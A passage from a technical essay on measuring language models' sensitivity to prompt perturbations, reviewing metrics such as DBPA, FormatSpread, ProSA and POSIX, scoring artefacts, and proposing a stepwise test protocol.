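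The last figure also shows the danger of very large samples. Almost any edit to a prompt changes the output probabilities a little, so with enough answers, even a shift of one percentage point that hardly any user would notice becomes statistically significant. A low p-value means that the evaluator has detected a change, but it is little evidence that the change matters.

### Problems with the effect size

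The effect size is supposed to show how much a perturbation matters, but ω has three weaknesses.

ω is usually above zero even when nothing has changed, because two small samples from the same distribution usually differ. Many of the non-significant values that Rauba and colleagues report are around 0.2. An evaluator should therefore compare ω with its average over the random splits.

Jensen-Shannon divergence also ignores how far apart two similarity scores are. The evaluator sorts the scores into bins, and the divergence treats neighboring bins as no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the scale. Suppose the model gives the same answer every time, and the perturbation replaces one word with a synonym. If P₀ is all 1.00, P₁ is all 0.98 and the two fall into different bins, ω is 1, the same as if the model had switched to the opposite advice. This is most likely at temperature 0. The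 drop in average similarity, 0.02 here, is more useful to report.

The third weakness is that DBPA never compares the perturbed answers with one another. Suppose a model recommends radiotherapy half the time and surgery half the time, but always recommends radiotherapy once the prompt is paraphrased. Two original answers agree half the time, and so do an original and a perturbed answer. P₀ and P₁ therefore have the same distribution, and collecting more answers makes the change no easier to detect. Running the test again with the prompts swapped solves the problem, because two perturbed answers always agree.

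The maximum mean discrepancy does not have this blind spot. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses it to check whether a company's online service is running the model it advertises. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within one set of answers, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between them. In the radiotherapy example, this is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and it would be zero if nothing had changed.

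### Personas and patients

In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, then added an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected the answers to stay the same with four medical personas and to change with four others (a comedian, a robot from the future, a child and a reviewer for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference). The table shows how many changes were significant at the 5% level.

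| Models | Medical personas | Other personas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Six other small models | 7 of 24 | 3 of 24 |

Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust, but Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. It fits the expected pattern better than GPT-4, whose answers changed significantly for only two of the four non-medical personas. Rauba and colleagues also didn't correct the significance levels for the number of tests. Among 72 tests, three or four would be significant by chance, and only two of the 18 significant results had a p-value below 0.001.

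A second experiment separated wanted from unwanted sensitivity. The prompts described a patient and asked for advice on cardiovascular disease under British guidelines. Some edits should change the advice, such as a cholesterol level that moves the patient into another risk group, and others should not, such as a new name. For each model, Rauba and colleagues computed the share of edits of each kind that caused a significant change. Phi-3 did best when they allowed a false alarm rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B did best at 5%.

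Because the two shares are separate, a model can't do well by ignoring every edit. But both shares depend on k, the number of answers per prompt, as well as on the model. With a larger k, more of the harmless edits would also cause significant changes.

### Dependence on the embedding model

Rauba and colleagues repeated the persona test with four embedding models. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

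| Persona | Ada | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | 0.21 | 0.07* | 0.07* | 0.03* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.17 | 0.09* | 0.08* | 0.05* |
| Robot from the future | 0.26* | 0.04* | 0.04* | 0.05* |
| Comedian | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.31* | 0.23* |
| Child | 0.33* | 0.48* | 0.41* | 0.35* |

They emphasise that the child and the comedian have the largest effects across embedding models, which is true for three of the four. Statistical significance varies much more between the models. The Ada scores match those for GPT-3.5 in the main experiment, where no medical persona had a significant effect. With each of the other three embedding models, all eight personas had a significant effect.

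Replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with another distance can have the same effect. With energy distance, which accounts for how far apart the scores are, the results for all eight personas were significant, compared with two under the Jensen-Shannon divergence. So whether GPT-3.5 counts as stable when told to act as a doctor depends partly on Ada and the choice of distance.

The doctor persona probably does change something, as the more sensitive versions indicate. But an embedding reflects tone and length as well as content, so the medical advice itself may not have changed. Before using an embedding model, an evaluator should test it on pairs of answers that people have already judged, including pairs that differ only by a "not" or a dose. If it scores "safe to take" and "not safe to take" as nearly identical, it can't detect the changes that matter most.

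Long prompts can also hide an effect. None of the eight personas had a significant effect when the prompt had 800 or 900 tokens, perhaps because a few words of instruction influence the output less in a long text.

### Comparing an edit with a harmless one

DBPA tests whether an edit has any effect, but auditors often want to know whether it has more effect than a harmless edit would. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the 14.9% alone doesn't show gender bias.

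Their remedy is to pair each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens, then test whether the targeted edit moves the output further. In a reanalysis of an earlier medical study, only 5 of 120 such tests were significant, when about six would be expected by chance at a 5% threshold. The method did find clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies, so it can detect real effects.

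Yang and colleagues also found that comparing answer probabilities question by question detects far more than counting changed answers. For measuring stability, though, the main result is the 14.1%. This is how often medical answers changed after a harmless rewording, including any changes that would have occurred without it.

### Three indices of prompt sensitivity

DBPA tests one perturbation of one prompt. Prompt-sensitivity indices summarise how a model responds to several versions of every question in a dataset.

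Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, introduced FormatSpread. It computes the accuracy for each prompt format p_i and subtracts the lowest from the highest:

spread = max_i accuracy(p_i) − min_i accuracy(p_i)

ProSA, which Zhuo and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares scores question by question. Let Y_i be the score for one question under prompt i, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With N prompts, the question's sensitivity is the average difference over all pairs:

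S = [2/(N(N − 1))] Σ_{i<j} |Y_i − Y_j|

The model's score is the average of S over all questions.

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, compare probabilities instead of scores. Let y_j be the model's answer to prompt x_j, and L_j its length in tokens. For one question,

ψ = [1/(N(N − 1))] Σ_i Σ_j (1/L_j) |ln[P(y_j|x_i)/P(y_j|x_j)]|

Each term measures how much the probability of an answer changes when another version of the prompt replaces the one that produced it. POSIX is the average of ψ over all questions and can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

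The table compares the indices on five invented multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always A. Each cell gives the model's one-token answer and its probability. Where the answers to the two prompts differ, each has a probability of 0.05 under the other prompt.

| Question | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | ProSA | POSIX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, 0.9 | A, 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A, 0.9 | B, 0.9 | 1 | 2.89 |
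| 3 | B, 0.9 | A, 0.9 | 1 | 2.89 |
| 4 | B, 0.9 | C, 0.9 | 0 | 2.89 |
| 5 | A, 0.9 | A, 0.5 | 0 | 0.59 |
| All | 60% right | 60% right | 0.40 | 1.85 |

The spread is zero because questions 2 and 3 change in opposite directions, which leaves the accuracy at 60%. ProSA counts both changes but does not count the one in question 4, where one wrong answer replaces another. POSIX reflects all three changes and the loss of confidence in question 5.

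POSIX has no upper limit, and a change of answer counts for more when the model is confident. For example, ψ is 0.41 when two answers swap probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but 4.60 when they swap probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Dividing by length also dilutes an early reversal, as in Maloyan's R_stab. Computing POSIX requires the probability of a given answer under a different prompt, so the model's answers alone aren't enough.

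### Results from 2023 and 2024

FormatSpread changes only details such as capital letters, spaces, separators and the numbering of options. Sclar and colleagues found that removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on one task from 4.3% to 82.6%. With ten random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points across models and numbers of examples in the prompt. With 320 formats, the median was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's largest spread on any task was 56 points.

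Sclar and colleagues also made two small formatting changes, one after the other, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, as often as it would if the three accuracies were in random order. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a format close to the original will give similar results, or that making one accuracy-lowering change after another will lead to the worst format.

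FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution for each format's accuracy, draws a value from each distribution, and tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions. It then updates that format's distribution and repeats. It uses half of the answers to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 51,200 answers per task, its estimate was within 1 point of the true spread among 320 formats, compared with within 4 points when the answers were divided equally among the formats.

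The spread depends on how many formats the evaluator tries. Sclar and colleagues expected it to grow by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks when they went from 10 formats to 20. Random error also widens the spread. If every format has a true accuracy of 80% and the evaluator tests each one on a different random set of 100 questions, the expected spread is about 12 points with 10 formats and 15 with 20, even though the format has no effect.

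Chatterjee and colleagues computed POSIX for small open models, using 20 variants of each prompt for each kind of change. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, changing the template had by far the largest effect. Mistral-7B, for example, scored 1.22 for templates, 0.11 for paraphrases and 0.07 for spelling errors. On open-ended requests, paraphrases usually had the largest effect. Adding one worked example to the MMLU prompts cut Mistral-7B's template score to 0.20, but the score of the version trained to follow instructions fell only from 1.46 to 1.39.

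The POSIX study found that larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to prompt changes, whereas Zhuo and colleagues, using ProSA, found that larger models tended to be less sensitive. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different models and indices. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat as an example of how sensitive older models could be.

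### Models from 2025 and 2026

On some tests, average accuracy now varies much less with the wording of the prompt. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and had a language model judge the answers, because rigid scoring can exaggerate sensitivity. GPT-4.1-mini was 96% accurate on a set of science questions, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point across templates. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared three prompts on 1,037 questions from law school admission tests and found no significant difference for any of eight models. Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0%.

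But these are averages, so changes on individual questions can cancel out. Human annotators checked 50 of Hua and colleagues' questions per dataset. On the science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy also varied by only half a point, yet the model answered 14% of the questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. GPT-4.1-mini did the same on 32% of the maths problems. Such changes matter to a user with one question, even though a company that reports benchmark scores can ignore them.

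In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of perturbations on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in points, for the most harmful perturbation of each kind.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding characters | Added context | Paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
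| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

On typos and spacing, Claude Opus 4.5 did only slightly better than Qwen 3 32B, and GPT-5 did worse. A single perturbation changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. But choosing the worst perturbation of each kind partly selects for scores that were low by chance, and GPT-5 would probably have done better with more reasoning.

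Romanou and colleagues also compute a brittleness score. If a model answers a question correctly under a share q of the prompts, the variance of its score on that question across prompts is q(1 − q). Brittleness is the average of this variance over all questions, divided by the total variance of the right-or-wrong scores. For the five invented questions, brittleness is 0.10/0.24 = 42%. When every answer is scored as either right or wrong, the numerator is ProSA's score multiplied by (N − 1)/(2N), so the only new step is dividing by the total variance.

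The division makes accurate models look brittle. Suppose a model is always right on 98 of 100 questions and right half the time on the other two. Its brittleness is about 50%, although the prompt affects only 2% of questions. So the finding that perturbations account for up to half of a model's variance doesn't mean that half its answers are unreliable. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so, as they acknowledge, the prompt component also includes ordinary sampling variation.

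Large format effects also persist. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks with the benchmark's standard prompt, which includes worked examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on all five. With a simpler prompt without examples, GPT-5.4 reached 92.9% on one task. The prompt caused its low scores, and the examples seem to have hurt its performance, though they usually helped the small models of 2024.

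### Designing a test

The perturbations should resemble the variation in inputs the model will receive in use. Typos and paraphrases are good tests for a public chatbot, while formatting changes matter more to a developer choosing a prompt template. Results for each kind of perturbation should be reported separately because their effects can differ. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by 6.5 points with typos and spacing changes, but by only 0.4 points with paraphrases.

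The sampling temperature should match the one the model is actually used at. Lowering it makes changes easier to detect but can make a harmless change of wording produce the maximum ω. Raising it makes the answers vary more, so detecting the same shift takes more samples. For short answers, extracting the choice or number and comparing that is safer than comparing embeddings.

The next table gives the cost of testing 100 questions with ten versions of each prompt, including the original.

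| Method | Answers to generate | Further computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FormatSpread, testing every format fully | 1,000 | None |
| ProSA | 1,000 | None |
| ProSA with each prompt run twice | 2,000 | None |
| POSIX | 1,000 | Probabilities for 9,000 pairs of prompt and answer |
| DBPA with 20 answers per prompt | 20,000 | 20,000 embeddings |

Embedding the answers adds little to the cost. At the January 2025 prices that Rauba and colleagues list, 2 to 13 cents per million tokens, embedding 20,000 answers of 200 tokens each would cost between 8 and 52 cents.

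DBPA would involve 900 tests here, one for each perturbed prompt. Without a correction, about 45 would be significant at the 5% threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides that threshold by 900, which gives 0.000056. To reach a p-value that low, the evaluator needs at least nine answers per prompt and 18,000 random splits. Rauba and colleagues note that less conservative corrections are possible.

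An evaluator who wants one score for the model, rather than 900 verdicts, can run each prompt twice. The ProSA score then measures how much the answers differ between versions of a prompt, and comparing the two runs shows how much they differ when the prompt stays the same. For a fixed number of calls, adding new questions usually makes an average more precise than repeating the same ones.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of programming tests, recommends a pilot with two or three runs. It also recommends computing the margin of error by resampling whole problems, because repeated answers to the same problem aren't independent. With 99 problems, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points between two prompts, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. An evaluator with 100 questions therefore shouldn't treat a non-significant result as evidence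 that a model is stable to within a point or two.

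## Checking a measure on language models

Several checks for classifiers also work for language models. An evaluator can try a measure on invented cases with known answers, test it on unfamiliar perturbations and control for confidence. Exact distances and attack leaderboards are harder to replace. No verifier can compute the distance to a decision boundary for a model that writes text, and researchers haven't agreed on an ε for sentences. A leaderboard like RobustBench needs one correct label for every input, which a request for advice doesn't have.

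### Substitutes for a known distance

For a language model, the closest equivalent to a correct label is an answer that a program can check. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) compares programs that a model builds from two formats of the same theory. It runs each program on a fixed set of numerical inputs, so judging correctness doesn't require a text matcher or a second language model.

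Paraphrases that people have judged equivalent can be used to test whether a model's answer stays the same when it should. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to write paraphrases and two automatic filters to remove those that changed the meaning. Five people then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 98.0% from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

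At 92.4% agreement, if every disagreement were a paraphrase that changed the question, a maths problem with eight paraphrases would have a 47% chance of including at least one such paraphrase. A stricter filter barely changed how often GPT-3.5's verdict on the original wording differed from its majority verdict on the paraphrases, which was 12.7% of problems under the old filter and 12.8% under the new one. For GPT-4.1-mini, this mismatch rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. Paraphrases that change the question may therefore explain a good part of the instability that remains in strong models, although the drop amounts to only about 13 problems.

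A test can detect a model that ignores its input by including edits that should change the answer. *SCORE* (2026) tests a system that uses retrieved documents to answer questions about hazards. The system's answers should stay the same when a question is paraphrased and change when the question names a different hazard or place.

A model can also look stable by refusing to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen-2.5-7B declined 97% of the questions and got 0.4% right. Its mismatch rate was 1.8%. GPT-4.1, which got 38% right, had a mismatch rate of 13.9%, nearly eight times as high.

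*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) avoids rewarding consistently wrong models by scoring robustness only on questions the model first answered correctly. This selection introduces a bias, because a model that gets a question right half the time by luck will tend to do worse on its second answer even when the prompt stays the same. Evaluators who select questions this way should apply the same selection to repeated runs of the unchanged prompt.

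### Repeated runs of the unchanged prompt

In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 tasks that required calling software functions. Each model attempted every task ten times at temperature 0. The verdict varied between attempts on one task for Llama-3.1-8B (0.7%), three for Llama-3.3-70B (2.0%) and four for Gemini 3.5 Flash (2.7%).

They then tried four harmless changes to the prompt, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. They report that the wording effect was 11 to 58 times as large as the variation between reruns. But that ratio divides a standard deviation for single tasks by one for the average of 150 tasks, which is much smaller for purely arithmetical reasons. The correlations and standard deviations in the paper are enough to put both on the same scale, the share of tasks on which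 two runs get different verdicts:

| Model | Same prompt | Two different wordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.3% | 3.5% |

For Llama-3.3-70B, a typical pair of wordings caused no more disagreement than running the same prompt twice. Llama-3.1-8B was more stable than the 70B model on reruns but less stable under rewording, so rerunning a prompt is not enough to measure stability under rewording. These percentages come from a handful of tasks.

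A test that reruns the model on the same input still needs a comparison against a harmless edit. When Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier study of bias in pain treatment, they found five significant demographic effects, but in four of the five cases a harmless edit had a significant effect too.

### How answer scoring creates apparent instability

Suppose a model always chooses the right option, but writes "B" with one prompt and "oxygen" with another. A scorer that accepts only the letter gives it 100% on the first prompt and 0% on the second, although the model's choice never changed.

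Hua and colleagues tested how much a model's measured sensitivity to prompt templates depends on the scoring method. They ran Gemma-2-9B on the science questions of ARC-Challenge with 12 templates, four of which numbered the answer options instead of lettering them. Under rigid scoring, which compared the probabilities of the answer options, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model compared each written answer with the correct one, the standard deviation was half a point.

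Rigid scoring also made the ranking of models less consistent across templates. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. The first three rows cover the same four open models, and the last covers all seven models in the study.

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Language model as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
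| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

MATH is the exception because its scoring program simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. A good rule-based scorer is therefore as reliable as a judge. On the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, the rankings still varied a lot when a judge scored the answers, so better scoring didn't remove all of the effect.

The artefact also appears in older models. With Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, switching to scoring with a judge cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 1.8. Some of the large formatting effects reported in older papers may also be scoring errors.

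Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their evidence supports this for average accuracy but not for single questions. Human graders gave the same verdict under all 12 templates for only 52% of the sampled questions on GPQA Diamond, and for 88% on SimpleQA, the most stable benchmark.

The study by Faghih and colleagues is the best reply so far, because it combines careful scoring with results for individual questions. They converted equivalent numbers to one form and, for factual questions, required at least three of four judge models to agree. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, paraphrasing usually changed accuracy by 0 to 5 points. But the mismatch rate reached 23%, and in one such case (Qwen-3-1.7B on TruthfulQA) the majority verdict was exactly as accurate as the original answers. GPT-4.1 gave conflicting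 answers to 8% of the question sets in a sample from MATH and 30% of those in SimpleQA.

The two studies mostly agree on the facts. In their reply, Faghih and colleagues relied on deterministic decoding to rule out random variation and reported no reruns of the same wording. This leaves a gap, because a busy server can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0.

Replacing a text matcher with a judge also adds a second model that may be sensitive to its prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent sets of instructions on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 7 of 10. Choosing the better of two responses is harder than comparing an answer with a known one, though. Hua and colleagues used two different judges for the easier task on ARC-Challenge and got nearly identical accuracies.

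### Whether measures agree

Chan, Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of measures in *How Perturbations Propagate* (September 2026). They applied six kinds of perturbation to 300 Wikipedia passages and tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

They measured the change in output as the edit distance between the texts a model generated from the clean and perturbed passages, divided by the length of the longer text. They also measured negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. The table gives the results for the smallest GPT-2 at a perturbation rate of 30%.

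| Perturbation | Change in output | Negative log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 3.92 |
| Random characters | 0.883 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.796 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.577 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.569 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.421 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.387 | 6.02 |

Random characters are the worst perturbation by change in output and random tokens are third, but the two swap places when ranked by likelihood. The rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.49.

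The perturbations ranked differently when their effects were measured on internal representations. The similarity between clean and perturbed hidden states gave an order close to the one for output, with the lowest similarity for random characters and typos and fairly high similarity for shuffling. The intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the hidden states vary in, rose most for random tokens. Some of these internal differences may not be real, because character edits, typos and word replacements can change the number of tokens in a passage, so that the comparison pairs positions that no longer correspond.

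Part of the disagreement comes from what each number measures. The likelihood appears to be that of the perturbed passage itself, and any good model should assign low probability to random tokens. The perturbation rates also aren't comparable. Replacing 30% of characters damages about 83% of five-letter words, while replacing 30% of words leaves the other 70% intact.

Likelihood can also improve as the damage increases. When Chan and colleagues raised the share of random characters from 30% to 50%, the change in output grew from 0.883 to 0.932, but the negative log-likelihood fell from 7.21 to 6.73. It probably fell because badly damaged words break into short tokens, which are individually easier to predict. A stability measure shouldn't improve with more damage, especially since Romanou and colleagues found that adding more edits of one kind makes performance worse.

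HotFlip is an attack that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens that raise the negative log-likelihood. On all six models, both output measures did show more harm from HotFlip's tokens than from random tokens at the same positions. This is unsurprising for likelihood, which HotFlip targets, so the change in output is better evidence. For the smallest GPT-2, that change was 0.64 with HotFlip and 0.57 with random tokens.

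### The test of R_stab and R_class

Maloyan compared his two measures on GPT-4o-mini. He wrote 20 prompts and made five small edits to each, such as inserting a word or changing the punctuation. R_stab averaged 0.115, with a standard deviation of 0.139 across prompts, and R_class was 0.050. This matched his expectation that R_stab would be at least as high as R_class.

This is weak support for R_stab, because with R_class at 0.050 almost any value would have met the condition. The experiment also departed from the definition, which requires supplying the same earlier tokens after both prompts. Maloyan had no access to the weights, so he let the model write each answer freely. Once one answer contains an extra word, its later tokens no longer line up with those of the other answer, and the probabilities at the same position can differ almost completely. The low score probably reflects this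 misalignment more than the direct effect of the edits. He also had probabilities for only the top 20 tokens at each position, which he notes makes R_stab too high.

For R_class, he counted an answer as changed if any part of the text differed, which happened in 95 of 100 cases. The experiment used 120 calls, 20 for the original prompts and 100 for the edited ones. He did not rerun the original prompts, so it is unknown how many of the 95 answers would have changed without any edit. A better test would use a model with downloadable weights, compute R_stab as defined, and check whether final recommendations change most often for the prompts with the lowest scores.

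### Internal measures and changed answers

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) compares an internal measure with ProSA's score, which is computed from the answers alone. The internal measure multiplies the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability by the distance between two prompts' hidden states. Within each of four model families, models with higher values were also more sensitive. But each family had only two or three models, and with two models, a positive slope has a 50% chance of appearing by luck.

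Better evidence comes from Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. They took multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly, tested six rewrites of each, and tried to predict which of the 2,394 rewrites would cause an error. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random failure above a random success:

| Predictor | AUROC |
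| --- | --- |
| Linear estimate of the distance to the boundary | 0.683 |
| Lead of the correct option on the original question | 0.869 |
| That lead plus two measurements of hidden states | 0.953 |

The linear estimate, which is closest to the classifier methods, did worse than confidence alone. Adding the hidden-state measurements to confidence did improve the score. These measurements are how far the rewrite moves the hidden state at layer 52 of 64 and how much that difference grows by layer 54. On Gemma 4 31B, a similar combination scored 0.910.

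The score is less useful in practice than one might expect from the 0.953. Computing it requires running the rewritten prompt through most of the network, and by then it is easier to finish the run and read the answer. Hu and colleagues also chose the layers using the same set of questions, so the result needs to be repeated on new ones. However, they found that frozen scores still ranked failures usefully on a second dataset.

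On that dataset, they also tried four orders of the answer options. Of the 32 rewrites that caused an error in at least one order, 28 caused an error in only one, and none did in all four. A prompt measured as fragile under one order may therefore be stable under another, so evaluators should test several orders before treating fragility as a property of the question. An AI system, not people, had screened these rewrites for changes in meaning.

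### What small open models can show

Testing a measure on a small model is enough to show that it is flawed. A score that depends on the scale of the hidden states, for example, has that flaw at any model size. A measure's success on a small model is much weaker evidence that it works on larger ones, because both the amount and the pattern of instability change with size.

In the Qwen-3 family, Faghih and colleagues found that the mismatch rate on school maths fell from 17.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 4.1% with 32 billion. Liu and Chu found that in the smaller Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 models, replacing a word in the second half of a template moved the hidden states more than replacing one in the first half. In Qwen1.5-4B, replacing a word in the first half moved them more. GPT-2 and Pythia showed no such reversal, so someone who studied only those older families would have missed it.

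Outsiders usually see only the answers of the largest closed models, and sometimes a few token probabilities, so they can't compute an internal measure. They can instead use open models to find a black-box measure that agrees with both the internal measure and actual failures. If the agreement holds as model size increases, up to the largest open models, they can then apply the black-box measure to the closed model. The closed model's developer could also run the internal tests.

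Closed services can also change during a test. Chen and colleagues recorded the model name the provider returned with every call and stopped the experiment if the name changed.

### A test protocol

The steps below start with the one that needs the fewest resources. The evaluator should set the pass conditions, including how large a difference must be to matter, before seeing the results.

| Step | What to do | Pass condition |
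| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Known cases | Score a reversal of advice, a harmless rewording, and a 50:50 split that becomes 100:0 | The reversal and the lost split both score as larger changes than the rewording |
| 2. Rescaling (internal measures only) | Rescale the hidden states without changing the outputs | The score stays the same |
| 3. Unchanged prompts | Treat reruns of the same prompt as if they were perturbations | At a 5% threshold, the measure flags about 5% of them or fewer |
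| 4. Judged edits | Have at least two people sort the edits into those that should and shouldn't change a checkable answer | Within each group, the score is higher where the answer really changed |
| 5. Second scorer | Score the answers again with a different program or judge | Models keep their order, except where the gap is within sampling error |
| 6. Increasing damage | Add more edits of the same kind, then compare an attack with random edits at the same positions | More edits never make the model look clearly more stable, and the attack scores worse than the random edits |
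| 7. Confidence | Predict changed answers from confidence alone, then add the measure, using new questions and new kinds of edit | Predictions improve, with a 95% confidence interval above zero |
| 8. Size and family | Repeat steps 3 to 7 on at least three families, up to the largest open models | The measure passes in every family, and its relation to failures doesn't reverse with size |
| 9. Closed model (black-box measures only) | Repeat steps 3 to 7 through the public service, with random edits only if no attack is available | The same conditions hold, and the model version stays the same throughout |

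Steps 4 and 7 need enough changed answers. In the experiment on Qwen3-32B, about 8% of the rewrites (193 of 2,394) caused an error. At that rate, 100 rewrites would produce only about eight errors, and 1,000 about 80. As with repeated answers, the confidence intervals should come from resampling whole questions.
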